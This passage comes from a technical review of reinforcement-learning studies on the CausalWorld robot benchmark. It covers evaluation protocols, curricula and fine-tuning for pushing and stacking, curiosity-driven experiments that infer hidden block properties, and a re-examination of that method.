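However, a PPO agent with 100 million steps had trained on about 400,000 different versions of Pushing, so a lack of variety cannot be the problem. Learning may instead have been hard because so much changed at once. PPO collected 120,000 steps, or about 480 Pushing episodes, for each round of learning. Under full randomisation, almost every episode had a different block, floor and goal, which makes it harder to tell whether a reward came from a good action or an easy setting.

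The invisible variables could matter more in Picking. If the agent grips a slippery block too loosely, the block falls, and the agent has to start again from the floor.

The experiment has no curriculum between goal randomisation and full randomisation, so it cannot show which of the added variables hurt performance. Curricula that each randomised the goal and one other variable would have been more informative. Block colours are an unlikely cause, because the small networks suggest that the agents used structured observations, which do not include colour.

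### What each score can diagnose

Mass is the only variable that the protocols move into space B by itself. P1 and P2 differ in nothing else, so a drop from P1 to P2 shows that the agent has trouble with heavier blocks. For the other variables, the best available evidence comes from comparing protocols that differ in several changes or in one change added to others:

| Comparison | Difference between the two tests |
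|---|---|
| P1 → P2 | mass moves from A to B |
| P6 → P8 | mass in B joins block and goal poses in B |
| P8 → P9 | floor friction in B joins poses and mass in B |
| P7 → P8 | poses and mass all move from A to B |
| P10 → P11 | every variable in the test moves from A to B |

Friction never moves into space B alone, but comparing an agent's scores on P8 and P9 gives some information about its effect. The comparison is useful only if the agent does reasonably well on P8. If it scores 0.05 there, its score can barely fall further on a rougher floor, so an unchanged score would not mean that the agent copes with friction.

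Other gaps are harder to work around:

- **Goals:** no protocol moves only the goal into space B. A low P6 score could come from the unfamiliar goal or from the unfamiliar starting pose.
- **Block size:** it moves into space B only in P11, together with other variables, and only in about half of the episodes.
- **Colour:** no protocol changes it alone, although the paper's abstract gives appearance as an example of something a user could test separately.
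- **Gravity:** P10 and P11 would be the only tests of it, and the released code leaves it out of both.

The meaning of a score also depends on how the agent trained. For an agent with default training, every protocol except P0 is a distribution shift, including those in space A. This agent trained with only one block mass, so a 40-gram block from space A is as new to it as a 50-gram block from space B, though less extreme. For an agent trained with goal randomisation, only P0 and P5 stay within the training conditions.

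An agent trained with full randomisation has trained across the ranges of all the space A protocols, so only P2, P6, P8, P9 and P11 take it outside them. This is the intended purpose of the A and B labels, but the agents trained this way learned almost nothing. A high score on P10 would show that such an agent had learned its training task, while the same score from an agent with default training would show strong generalization. A ranking by P10 scores therefore makes sense only if it also gives each agent's curriculum.

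The labels would fit even less well in Towers. According to CausalWorld's code, each block in the default tower weighs 80 grams, which is within the general space B range for mass. The tower is 3.5 cm wide, while the paper's space A for towers starts at 8 cm. An agent trained on this default would encounter lighter blocks in a space A mass test and familiar masses in a space B test.

Users can fill most of the gaps themselves. The protocol code in CausalWorld selects variables by name, so a test of floor friction alone in space B takes one line:

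`ProtocolGenerator(name='rough_floor', first_level_regex='floor_friction', second_level_regex='', variable_space='space_b')`

In each episode, this protocol sets the floor's friction to a value between 0.6 and 0.8 and leaves everything else at its default. A researcher could run the separate tests that the product formula allows by using one such protocol for each variable, along with its counterpart in space A.

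### Stacking since 2020

In 2020, Ahmed and colleagues thought that the model-free methods of the time could not solve the hardest tasks unless the agents had more built-in knowledge. This was a judgement about particular methods on this robot. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) had already described a different simulated robot that learned to stack six blocks by combining reinforcement learning with 100 recorded demonstrations.

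The demonstrations were the main difference from the CausalWorld experiment, whose agents had to learn stacking from a dense reward alone. Even the demonstrators found the task hard, and they discarded more than half of their recordings because they had knocked the tower over while letting go of a block. The 2017 task was also easier in that the bottom block was already in place, so a tower of six took five moves and a tower of two would have taken one.

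In *Offline Imitation Learning with Variational Counterfactual Reasoning*, Sun, He and colleagues (2023) later used demonstrations to train agents on all the CausalWorld task generators, including Stacking2 and the four harder ones. The agents learned entirely from recorded behaviour, without rewards or practice in the simulator. A few recordings came from an expert, and a much larger set was of unknown quality.

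Their method, OILCA, makes additional expert data in four steps:

1. It trains a model that predicts the next state from the current state, the action and a hidden variable, which stands for features of the environment that the recordings do not show.
2. It takes a step from an expert recording and estimates the hidden variable for it.
3. It keeps that estimate, swaps in a state and action from the other recordings, and predicts what would have happened next.
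4. A policy trained on the original expert recordings chooses an action for the predicted state, and the pair joins the expert data.

The recordings came from space A, with changes only to the stage's colour and friction and the floor's friction. The tests used space B. OILCA did better than all six rival methods on every task. On the stacking and building tasks, the average returns over five seeds were:

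| Task | Best rival method | OILCA |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking2 | 497 | 832 |
| Towers | 785 | 995 |
| Stacked Blocks | 1,597 | 2,618 |
| Creative Stacked Blocks | 882 | 1,348 |
| General | 648 | 891 |

These are large improvements, but they do not show that OILCA can stack blocks. A return is the total reward over an episode, not the fractional success. At the default rate, a 20-second Stacking2 episode has 500 steps. Fractional success adds at most 1 to the reward at each step, so even an agent that held both blocks perfectly in place throughout would earn at most 500 from it. A return of 832 must involve a different scale or large rewards for something else, and it cannot be converted into fractional success.

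Returns are not comparable across tasks either, because episodes with more blocks last longer and the reward terms differ. OILCA earned 405 in Pushing, less than half of its return in Stacking2, but these returns do not show which task it performed better. The published comparison also gives only space B results, so readers cannot tell how much performance the agents lost in moving from A to B. To show whether an agent has solved Stacking2, a study would need to report fractional success, ideally in both spaces and with the share of episodes above 0.9.

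Some newer research uses CausalWorld for much simpler movements. In *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), only one of the robot's three fingers can move, and the agent must touch a target object without first touching any of the others.

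## Fine-tuning and curricula for pushing blocks

None of the three training curricula of 2020 fell between changing only the goal and changing everything, and none got harder as training went on. In 2024, Wang and Yan Jin, engineers at the University of Southern California, trained SAC agents on Pushing while a single variable (the block's size, the goal, or the block's weight) changed from episode to episode. They wanted to know whether an agent learns the full task faster if it first practises on an easier version in which that variable stays fixed.

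An agent can get this practice through fine-tuning, where a network finishes training on one task and then trains on another, or through a curriculum, where the tasks get harder within a single training run.

### Which changes the agent could observe

| Variable | Easy version | Full task | In the agent's observation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block size (each side) | 7.5 cm | 3.5 to 9.5 cm | yes |
| Goal | one point, 8 cm from the centre | any direction, up to 15 cm from the centre | yes |
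| Block weight | 150 g | 15 to 500 g | no |

The agents received CausalWorld's structured observation, which includes the block's size and the goal's position but not the block's mass. Wang and Jin tried adding hidden variables of this kind. They report, without giving figures, that this could make performance worse, perhaps because the extra inputs distracted the agent from the ones that show the goal and its progress. They also tried camera images with several kinds of encoder, but no agent learned to push from the images.

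A policy that observes the goal can push left in one episode and right in the next, but if it cannot observe the block's weight, it has to learn behaviour that works tolerably for every block.

Wang and Jin set their own ranges, and their weight range extends far beyond CausalWorld's presets, which stop at 100 grams. More than four-fifths of the weights in the full task exceed that limit, as does the fixed weight in the easy version.

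The reward differs from the original too, although Wang and Jin attribute it to Ahmed and colleagues. With f as the distance from the fingers to the block and g as the distance from the block to the goal, their formula is

R = 100 · (B ∩ G)/(B ∪ G) + 750 (fₜ₋₁ − fₜ) + 250 (gₜ₋₁ − gₜ).

Intersection over union, the metric used here, divides the overlap between block and goal by the volume of their union, whereas fractional success divides it by the goal's volume. This makes it stricter. A 6.5 cm cube that stops 1 cm short of its goal has a fractional success of 0.85 but an intersection over union of 0.73.

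The increase in the overlap weight from 1 to 100 matters more. Under the new formula, a single step with the block exactly in place earns four times as much as moving it 10 cm closer. Under the original, it took 25 such steps to earn as much as that move. The agent therefore can't earn most of the reward until it can get the block onto the goal, which is why Wang and Jin start with an easier task. Practice on the easy version might help less under the original reward.

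### Copying the whole network or only the policy

Wang and Jin trained agents on the easy version and then moved them to the full task. Some agents kept both of SAC's networks, the actor (or policy) and the critic, while others kept only the actor and started with a new, random critic. A baseline agent learned the full task from scratch. Each learning curve comes from ten random seeds.

| What varied | Whole network copied | Only the policy copied |
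|---|---|---|
| Size | higher starting reward, faster convergence | no clear gain |
| Goal | higher starting reward, faster convergence, higher final reward | no clear gain |
| Weight | higher starting reward, then large swings and much worse than the baseline | slightly better than the baseline |

Wang and Jin suggest that the copied critic misestimates the value of actions when it cannot observe what has changed. As a made-up example, suppose a certain push has a value of 8 with a 150-gram block and 2 with a 450-gram block. A critic trained only on 150 grams has learned the value 8. If both weights are equally common in the full task, the best single estimate is 5, and the critic has to revise its estimate using results that vary between 8 and 2. If the two values belonged to different goals instead, the critic could keep the 8 and learn the 2 separately, because the goal is one of its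 inputs.

This is a reasonable explanation, but the experiment had only one hidden variable. Weight also differed from the other variables in its range, with the heaviest block 33 times as heavy as the lightest. A cleaner test would copy the whole network in two groups of agents, showing the block's weight to one group and hiding it from the other.

Newer work on other robots suggests that a copied critic can do harm even without a hidden variable. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) describes a critic trained on 64 tasks and then moved to new scenes and objects. It started well ahead of a fresh critic, lost its lead within one round of training and then fell behind. One possible cause is loss of plasticity, in which a network learns more slowly after long training. In *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), pre-training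 both the critic and the policy worked better than pre-training the policy alone in some environments but not all.

Briefly training the critic first may also improve the weak results for copying only the policy. A random critic guides the policy badly at first, so the policy can lose its skill before the critic becomes useful. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) also pre-trains only the policy, but it warms up the new critic on recorded data before practice resumes. Wang and Jin describe no such warm-up, so their experiment may understate how much a policy can carry over by itself.

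### Learning to grasp before learning to push

Pre-training also takes time, so Wang and Jin looked for a quicker task to start with. They trained agents to close the three fingers around the block while moving it as little as possible, then fine-tuned them on pushing to random goals. These agents did about as well as those that had first learned to push to a fixed goal, with a tenth of the pre-training time. Only the pre-training was shortened, because both groups still had to learn the full task.

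Wang and Jin conclude that grasping was the only useful thing the other agents had learned from pushing to a fixed goal. That fits the 2020 results, in which agents trained with one goal failed on new ones. But similar learning curves don't prove that the two groups carried over the same skill. Wang and Jin also tested this only with changing goals, so learning to grasp might prepare agents less well for blocks of unfamiliar size or weight.

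### When to move on to the harder task

The two-stage curricula went straight from the easy version to the full task. The three-stage curricula added an intermediate task with a narrower range, such as weights from 50 to 250 grams. Wang and Jin designed the stages by hand and tried several switching times. They give these times in time steps but more likely mean episodes, since 1,200 time steps would be only about five episodes of Pushing at CausalWorld's default settings, and their later work gives similar numbers in episodes.

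For **size**, the best method overall was a two-stage curriculum that switched at 1,200, which converged faster than learning from scratch and reached a higher final reward. Agents that switched at 800 had not learned enough, and those that switched at 1,800 ended with a lower reward, apparently because they had adapted too closely to the single size. The three-stage curriculum helped early, but performance dropped at both switches and finished no better than the baseline.

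The paper's table of curricula probably contains a mistake. It gives the same size range for the intermediate and full tasks. If that were correct, the second switch would have changed nothing, and the second drop would be hard to explain.

For the **goal**, three stages worked better than two, but neither curriculum improved on the baseline's total reward. Fine-tuning the whole network was the best method. An agent that practices with a single goal does not learn to aim, so it still has to learn this once the goal starts to vary. A curriculum was also less necessary here, since the model-free agents of 2020 had learned to push blocks to random goals without one.

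For weight, a two-stage curriculum again worked best, but with a much earlier switch, at 400, before the agent had mastered the fixed weight. Switching at 800 made performance drop. Adding an intermediate stage made the drop smaller but did no better than the early switch.

A curriculum also passes on the whole network, including the critic, because the same agent keeps training. Yet a short first stage with one weight helped, while transferring the whole network after full pre-training hurt. The harm may therefore depend on how long the critic has trained on a single weight, as well as on whether the weight is hidden.

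### How the agents did outside their training range

Wang and Jin tested the best version of each method for 100 episodes within the training range and 100 within a wider one. They widened the ranges by about 67% for size, 13% for the goal and 21% for weight. Each test changed only the variable that the agent had trained on, which fills the gaps for goal and size in CausalWorld's own protocols.

The paper is also inconsistent about the size of the blocks, whose sides start at 3.5 cm in the text and 1.5 cm in the table. The text's range is probably the right one, because widening its 6 cm span by 67% adds a round 4 cm, while widening the table's 8 cm span by the same percentage would add 5.4 cm. The other two percentages also match round numbers, 2 cm for the goal's distance and 100 grams for the weight.

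On this reading, the goal and weight tests went only slightly beyond training, with goals up to 17 cm from the centre and blocks up to 600 grams. If test values were drawn evenly from the whole widened range, only about 12 of the 100 goal episodes and 17 of the 100 weight episodes lay outside the training range. An agent could fail every episode outside that range and still have a decent average score.

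Wang and Jin publish the fractional success scores as a bar chart, so the order of the methods is more reliable than any value read off the bars. The order mostly matched the order of the training rewards. For size, the two-stage curriculum was best both within and outside the training range. There were two exceptions:

- For the goal, the three-stage curriculum generalized better than its training reward suggested.
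- For weight, agents that had kept only their policy did better than the baseline and the three-stage curriculum in both tests, although they had learned hardly any faster than the baseline.

With 100 episodes, the standard error of an average score can be as high as 0.05, so small differences between methods could be due to chance. Wang and Jin also picked the best of several switching times before the test, and there was no equivalent choice for the baseline. The results come from a single task, so the best switching times may not carry over to other tasks.

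### From pushing to stacking

Wang and Jin (2025), in *Knowledge Capture, Adaptation and Composition (KCAC)*, applied the approach to stacking two blocks. They made the task easier by starting the bottom block in its final position, so the agent had to place only the upper one, but agents trained with the original reward still never learned to move it.

Wang and Jin removed the condition that tied the upper block's reward to the lower block's position, and another that required the agent to lift the block before moving it sideways. With the new reward, agents learned to stack without a curriculum, but they had not reached full success after 2,500 episodes.

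A curriculum then made learning faster. The best one had 60 episodes of grasping, 900 of picking the block up and about 540 of stacking. The total of 1,500 episodes was 40% fewer than with direct training, and the success rate was 10% higher. But the new reward made a larger difference, since without it the agents had ignored the upper block.

Wang and Jin also tried to explain when an agent should switch tasks. They scored the similarity of two tasks from 0, if the tasks share no reward terms, to 1, if they share all of them. For grasping and stacking, which scored 0.4, agents did best when they switched early, after 60 episodes, and used a high learning rate, which means large changes to the network at each update. For picking and stacking, which scored 0.8, they did best with a switch after 1,800 episodes and a low learning rate.

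Three pairs of tasks are too few to establish a rule. The high learning rate also came with a batch four times as large and other adjustments, so its effect can't be separated from theirs. Picking is harder to learn than grasping, which could explain the longer first stage even if task similarity had no effect.

### Letting software choose the tasks

Wang and Jin chose every stage by hand. *Causal-Paced Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) automates the choice by estimating how much each new task differs from those the agent has already learned. The method trains several small networks to predict what happens in the familiar tasks. If their predictions disagree on a new task, it treats that task as causally different. The curriculum gives more weight to such tasks and to those on which the agent earns more reward.

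Cho and colleagues used CausalWorld only to check this signal. They trained the networks on a random policy's movements in one version of the General task, then tested them on three versions with larger blocks, larger actions and larger rewards. The networks' predictions of states, actions and the effects of actions differed more from each version to the next, while differences in their reward predictions showed no clear trend. When the researchers changed one factor at a time, larger blocks affected the state predictions and larger actions affected the action predictions.

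However, networks tend to disagree about any input unlike their training data, whether or not the causal relations have changed. The check shows that the signal detects unfamiliar conditions, but not that it detects causal differences specifically.

Cho and colleagues did not train any agents with the curriculum in CausalWorld. They tested it in two simpler simulations, with mixed results. When a point had to pass through a narrow gate, their method earned a return of 6.17, against 5.6 for the best competing method. On the hardest setting for a two-legged walker, it led midway through training but finished behind the same competing method, 102 to 124.

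## Agents that run experiments to find hidden object properties

Wang and Jin's pushing agents could not observe a block's weight. A person in that position would pick the block up first. Sontakke, Mehrjou and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Curiosity*, gave agents in CausalWorld a similar ability. Before a task begins, the agent handles the block in a few set ways and works out from the results whether it is heavy or light, large or small. The method has five steps:

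1. The agent gets a set of blocks that differ in mass, size and shape, each in its own copy of the environment.
2. It searches for one sequence of movements that, applied to every block, produces two clearly different kinds of outcome.
3. It labels each block 0 or 1 according to the outcome. The label is a binary code for one property.
4. It takes the blocks that share a label and searches for another sequence that splits them again, which gives a code for another property.
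5. When it meets a new block, it runs the sequences it has found and adds the resulting codes to its observation.

Nobody tells the agent which properties exist or which blocks are heavy. A person looks at the groups afterwards and decides that 1 means "heavy".

### Why some actions make better tests

If a block doesn't move when pushed, it may be heavy or the floor may be rough, and pushing harder doesn't reveal which. Floor friction no longer matters once the block is off the floor, so with a perfect grip, whether it rises depends only on its weight.

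Sontakke and colleagues generalize from this example. At each moment only some of the hidden properties affect what happens next, and the agent's action helps determine which ones. A good experiment is a sequence of actions in which only one property affects what happens from beginning to end.

Their definition of a causal factor has two parts. A property h counts as one if some action sequence a sorts the blocks' movements into groups separated by more than a chosen distance ε, and if setting h to different values v and v′ changes what the agent is likely to observe:

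P(o | do(h = v), a) ≠ P(o | do(h = v′), a).

Here o is the recorded movement of the block. The "do" is an intervention by the simulator's user, who can set the mass, while the agent has to work with the blocks it gets. The definition also depends on the robot, because a property that none of its movements can reveal does not count as a causal factor.

### The curiosity reward

The agent has no way to count the properties that influenced an outcome, so its reward uses simplicity as a stand-in. If mass, size and friction act independently, each should add its own information to the outcomes. Outcomes with few causes should therefore take less information to describe. The agent looks for the action sequence

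a* = argmin [ L(M) + L(O | M) ],

where O is the set of recorded movements, M is a model that sorts them into two groups, and L is the length of a description. L(M) covers the model itself, and L(O | M) covers whatever the two groups leave unexplained. The model always has two groups, so L(M) never changes, and the reward is simply −L(O | M).

To calculate it, Sontakke and colleagues use distances between movements:

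R(a) = min d(C₁, C₂) − max d(C₁, C₁) − max d(C₂, C₂).

The first term is the smallest distance between a block in group C₁ and a block in group C₂. The other two terms are the largest distances between blocks within each group. The reward is high when the blocks in each group are close together and the two groups are far apart. It does not depend on a goal, so the agent can practise without a task.

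### Four blocks, two masses and two sizes

Suppose there are four blocks, and the agent can try four movements. The results below, in centimetres, are invented.

| Movement | Light, small | Light, large | Heavy, small | Heavy, large | Best possible R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm grasp, then a lift too weak for heavy blocks | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Short push | 8 | 12 | 2 | 6 | −2 |
| Finger sweep that misses small blocks | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
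| Loose grasp that holds only large blocks, then the same weak lift | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The firm lift separates mass from size. It raises both light blocks by about the same amount and leaves both heavy ones down, so R = 9 − 1 − 0 = 8. The finger sweep separates size from mass, provided the finger follows a fixed path and pushes as hard as needed, because it then moves the large blocks 3 cm whatever they weigh.

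The push confounds mass with size, because light blocks slide further and so do large ones, which the finger reaches sooner. The four distances all differ. Sorting the blocks by mass gives R = 2 − 4 − 4 = −6, and even the best split, which separates one block from the other three, gives only −2.

The push becomes useful after the agent has sorted the blocks by mass, because any difference in distance within a group must then come from size. Among the light blocks, the small one slides 8 cm and the large one 12 cm. Among the heavy blocks, the small one slides 2 cm and the large one 6 cm. R is 4 in both groups.

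Sontakke and colleagues describe this sorting as an intervention on the agent's beliefs. In causal terms it is closer to observation, since the agent selects blocks it thinks are alike but doesn't change them. This works as long as the set includes every combination of mass and size. If all the heavy blocks were also large, sorting by mass would also sort by size, and the agent could not tell which of the two it had measured unless someone supplied a small heavy block.

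Maximising the reward R does not guarantee that the agent has isolated one property, because two properties can act together to cause a simple outcome. The loose grasp, for example, lifts only the block that is both light and large. This gives two perfectly tight groups and the highest score in the table, but the label only separates the light, large block from all the others. A person who read it as a code for mass would mistake the light, small block for a heavy one.

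### How the planner finds an experiment

The agent finds its movements with the cross-entropy method, a search by repeated sampling. In Sontakke and colleagues' experiments, each round works as follows:

1. The planner samples 30 plans from a probability distribution over the robot's movements, which starts out uniform. Each plan is a series of six control signals.
2. The robot carries out every plan on every block, starting from the same state each time.
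3. The planner sorts the results of each plan into two groups and calculates R.
4. It keeps the best 10% of the plans, which means three, and shifts the distribution towards them.

After ten rounds, the planner has tried 300 plans on each of the 60 blocks, a total of 18,000 attempts to find a test for just the first property.

The planner fixes all six signals in advance, so the robot does not react to how the block moves. This keeps the test the same for every block, but it rules out experiments such as lifting gradually harder until the block leaves the floor.

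The agent searches again within each group it has made, so finding K properties takes up to 2ᴷ − 1 searches, or 7 for three properties and 1,023 for ten. Sontakke and colleagues acknowledge this exponential growth but say that human scientists who vary one factor at a time have the same problem.

Testing a new block afterwards takes only one experiment per property, but the simulator resets the block before each experiment. With a physical robot, a person would have to put the block back, or the robot would have to learn to do it.

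### The behaviours that emerged

Sontakke and colleagues gave the agents three sets of blocks. In the first version of the paper, one set had 6 blocks that differed only in mass, another had 24 blocks with six masses and four sizes, and the largest had 48 blocks that also came in two shapes. The final version, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2021, has sets of 5, 30 and 60 blocks.

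The agents learned to lift blocks to sort them by weight, or in some runs to push them instead. They learned to lift when the reward included only the block's height, and to push along a floor axis when it included only the block's position on that axis. The agents discovered how to move their fingers without being shown, but the researchers' choice of coordinate already favoured one kind of experiment.

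With the largest set, the agent sorted the blocks into a tree in which, according to Sontakke and colleagues, each level corresponds to a single property. They illustrate the tree but do not report its purity, the share of blocks in each group that have the same value of that level's property, so it is hard to say how cleanly the codes separate mass, size and shape. Sorting errors would also carry over to later levels, because a heavy block in the light group disturbs the search for the next property.

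Simulated bodies outside CausalWorld behaved similarly. A four-legged "ant", for example, reared up on its hind legs, which the researchers interpret as a way to gauge its own mass.

### Reusing the experiments as skills

Learning to lift a block to weigh it also teaches a robot most of what it needs to lift a block for a reward. Sontakke and colleagues trained planners for 600,000 time steps with curiosity as their only reward, then retrained them on two tasks, lifting a block to a set height and sending it in a set direction. These planners started with higher rewards than planners trained from scratch, but both kinds ended at the same level.

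The paper also reports that agents learned such skills from curiosity with about 2.5 times less data than a planner needed to learn similar behaviour from a task reward. However, the two kinds of training have different standards of success, since a curious agent does well by lifting the light half of the blocks and leaving the heavy half on the floor, while an agent with a task reward has to lift them all.

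That conflict also explains why agents did worse when Sontakke and colleagues trained them on the curiosity and task rewards together. Every heavy block that the agent learned to lift earned task reward but made the groups harder to tell apart. This kind of curiosity therefore works better as a separate phase before the task.

### Zero-shot tests on heavier blocks

To find out whether the codes help with unfamiliar blocks, Sontakke and colleagues trained PPO agents to move a block to a goal and turn it the right way. The experiment had two versions:

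| | Mass only | Mass and size |
|---|---|---|
| Training blocks | 10 masses from 100 to 500 g | 5 masses from 100 to 500 g, each in 2 sizes (1 and 5 cm) |
| Test blocks | 700 and 750 g | 700 and 750 g, both 5 cm |
| Numbers in the agent's input | 56 + 1 code | 56 + 2 codes |

Sontakke and colleagues compared these agents with a "generalist", which trained on the same blocks but had no codes, and a "specialist", which also had no codes and trained only on the test blocks. Averaged over ten random seeds, the agents with codes earned clearly more reward on the test blocks than either. Their lead over the generalist was larger when both mass and size varied. Sontakke and colleagues report these results as reward curves, so the gain is hard to quantify or to compare with fractional success in other CausalWorld studies.

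All the test blocks were heavy because large, light blocks sometimes ended up at the goal by accident. Both test blocks are heavier than any training block, so a mass code that works properly labels them "heavy", the same as a 450-gram training block. The code therefore gives the agent only one bit of information, and the agent has to make the rest of the adjustment to 700 grams by observing how the block moves. That bit could still help a lot, because it lets the policy handle light and heavy blocks differently.

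The size code may have been redundant. The 56 numbers match the length of CausalWorld's standard observation for one block and one goal, which already includes the block's size. If the agents received that observation, the size code repeated information they already had, and the larger lead in the mass-and-size version does not show that discovering a second hidden property helped. The small blocks are also physically impossible as described, since a 1 cm cube that weighs 100 grams is more than four times as dense as osmium, the densest natural element.

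The generalist had no memory and did not receive the true mass. A stronger comparison would have included an agent with a memory, which could estimate the mass during the task, to show whether a separate round of experiments is worthwhile. It would also have included an agent that received the true mass, to show how much is lost by reducing a mass to "heavy" or "light".

### The 2025 re-examination

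Nobody had measured how accurately the method identifies properties until Arana-Catania and Guo (2025), in *Parameter Estimation using Reinforcement Learning Causal Curiosity*, tested it in CausalWorld with a single cube. They varied five properties:

| Property | Usual value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 250 g | 10 to 500 g |
| Size (each side) | 7.5 cm | 5 to 10 cm |
| Lateral friction, which resists sliding | 1 | 0.1 to 1 |
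| Spinning friction, which resists turning on the spot | 0.001 | 0.001 to 1 |
| Gravity (downward, m/s²) | 9.81 | 1 to 11.5 |

Each experiment had 20 versions of the environment, half with low values of one property and half with high values. The planner had to find movements that distinguished the two halves. Arana-Catania and Guo compared the cross-entropy planner with one that used PPO to train a neural network.

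They also changed the reward to

R = F1 + 0.1 · S.

F1 measures how well the groups match the true labels, penalizing both blocks wrongly put into a group and blocks wrongly left out. S is the silhouette score, which compares each block's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. It approaches 1 when the groups are tight and far apart. The original reward depended only on how well the groups separated, so the 2025 agents had help from the true labels during training that the original agents did not.

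Both planners sorted every version correctly when only one property varied, whichever property it was. The average silhouette score was 0.896 for the cross-entropy planner and 0.873 for PPO.

They still made no mistakes when Arana-Catania and Guo narrowed the ranges in six steps to about a thousandth of their original width. At that point the robot could distinguish cubes of 10.0 to 10.2 grams from cubes of 10.4 to 10.7 grams. Much of this precision comes from the simulator, which provides exact positions. A physical robot would have to detect the same differences despite camera noise and small variations in its own movements.

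Narrowing the gap between the low and high ranges made the task harder. When the gap was about 4% of each range's width, silhouette scores fell by about a quarter. Most labels were still correct, but F1 dropped to 0.90 for mass with PPO and to 0.95 for spinning friction with the cross-entropy planner. A binary code is less suited to blocks whose weights vary continuously than to blocks that are either light or heavy.

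### Where the method failed to isolate a property

The serious failures occurred when a second property varied at random. The table gives the F1 scores for each pair of properties, first for the cross-entropy planner and then for PPO. Arana-Catania and Guo left out the pairing of mass and gravity because the effects of the two properties partly cancel.

| Property to identify | Mass also varies | Size also varies | Lateral friction also varies | Spinning friction also varies | Gravity also varies |
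|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | – | 0.85 / 0.95 | 0.95 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | – |
| Size | 1.00 / 1.00 | – | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Lateral friction | 0.85 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 0.60 | – | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Spinning friction | 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.75 / 1.00 | – | 0.65 / 0.75 |
| Gravity | – | 0.90 / 0.75 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | – |

All the scores are multiples of 0.05, so each is probably the share of the 20 versions that got the right label. If so, a score of 0.55 means 11 right out of 20, while guessing would get about 10.

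Size was easy to identify whatever else varied. Arana-Catania and Guo explain that size is the only property of the cube that affects where a finger makes contact, which is also why the finger sweep works in the four-block example. Spinning friction was the hardest to identify because it matters only when the cube turns, and a change in mass or size easily hides its effect.

The groups could be well separated even when the planners got the labels wrong. For spinning friction with size also varying, the silhouette scores were 0.701 and 0.767, but the labels were barely better than guesses. The planners had apparently found movements that sorted the cubes by another property, most likely size. An agent with only the original curiosity reward could not have detected the error.

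Arana-Catania and Guo's table does not fully support their claim that this situation is a hard limit of the method. When size varied, the cross-entropy planner identified lateral friction perfectly, but PPO scored only 0.60. PPO identified spinning friction perfectly when lateral friction varied, while the cross-entropy planner scored 0.75. In both cases a suitable sequence of movements existed, and one of the planners failed to find it. Arana-Catania and Guo deliberately did not tune the planners for each experiment, so a longer search might fix some of the other failures too. The evidence for a real limit is strongest where both planners did badly, as with spinning friction when mass or size varied.

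They also tested properties that depend on each other by making the friction values depend partly on gravity. The planners got nearly everything right, but linked properties can be easier to sort than independent ones because a clue about gravity is also a clue about friction. The agent learns the values, but the result doesn't establish which property causes which. In *Incentivizing Exploration With Causal Curiosity as Intrinsic Motivation*, Aoun Durand, Joffily and Khamassi (2024) raise the related objection that the original method never builds an explicit causal model. Their agent builds one and earns its curiosity reward when that model changes.

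### Does the criticism reach the original claims?

In one set of the original experiments, only mass varied. In the larger sets, the agent had to make its first split while mass and size varied together, and in one of those sets shape varied too. Arana-Catania and Guo say that the original experiments varied one property at a time and held the others constant, but this is true only of the mass-only set.

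The original agents also had an easier task because they could start with any property, while the 2025 planners had to identify a particular one. If size is the easiest property to detect, an agent using the original method can sort the blocks by size first and then look for a test of mass among blocks of similar size. The 2025 results give some support to this strategy. The planners always identified size, and they made no errors with mass when nothing else varied and the light and heavy ranges were far apart.

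However, a binary code holds size only roughly constant. In the 2025 experiment, the cubes in the "small" group ranged from 5 to 6.7 cm, and that variation could interfere with a test of mass. Neither study measured the size of this effect. A direct test would run the complete tree with the original reward and no true labels, then count how many blocks received the right code at each level.

The re-examination did not repeat the tests on heavier blocks or the retraining on lifting, so it does not change the evidence that codes and practised movements can help with later tasks. That evidence still has the limits of the original comparison. The claim that each code isolates one property is in more doubt. For mass with size varying, the pair closest to the original experiments, the planners scored 0.85 and 0.95 even with the answer key, which is decent but short of clean separation. The failures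 with friction fall outside what Sontakke and colleagues tested in CausalWorld, so they count mainly against using the method for any chosen property.

### Later ways to measure by handling

The agent CausalCF, by He and colleagues, builds on this method. In *GalilAI*, Sontakke, Iota and colleagues (2021) had agents experiment for a different purpose, to detect when an environment lies outside the range of tasks they trained on. This check is useful before relying on a binary code, because an agent that can answer only "heavy" or "light" cannot report that a block is heavier than any it has encountered.

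*PhysCaP*, a robotic system from August 2026, plans with the help of a large model that interprets images. *PhysCaP* (2026) reports that such models cannot reliably infer hidden properties from vision alone, so the robot handles objects and measures their mass and stiffness with its ordinary gripper and joint sensors. Its designers wrote a measuring procedure for each property in advance. This avoids the long search and the uncertainty about what a label means, but the robot cannot discover a property that its designers did not think of.

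A robot may not need a separate experiment for each property. *PhyPush* (2026) estimates physical properties from the speed of the robot's hand during a single push, using a neural network with some physics built in. The hand's speed throughout a push provides more information than sorting the results into two groups. *Online Adaptation to Latent Physical Properties for Learning from Demonstration* (2026) estimates properties during the task itself. It describes two earlier systems, one for wiping with sponges and one for stirring food ingredients, that needed a separate round of exploration first.

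## Adding counterfactual prediction to a pushing agent

Sontakke and colleagues' agents learned about a block by handling it, then passed what they learned to the policy as an extra input. CausalCF, an agent built by He and colleagues, keeps the extra input but takes it from a network trained to answer counterfactual questions. The team also tested its agents on all twelve CausalWorld protocols, which few studies have done.

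### What a counterfactual is

A counterfactual says what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. The earlier example of sliding blocks needs one more variable to show this, the strength of the push (F), where 1 is the standard push:

D = 160 · F/M + U₂.

As before, half the blocks weigh 20 grams and half weigh 80. Suppose a block moves 2.1 cm under the standard push. To find how far it would have moved if the push had been twice as strong:

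1. Work back from the result to the hidden quantities. The block must weigh 80 grams, and U₂ was 0.1.
2. Set F to 2 and leave everything else as it was.
3. Calculate the new distance, 160 · 2/80 + 0.1 = 4.1 cm.

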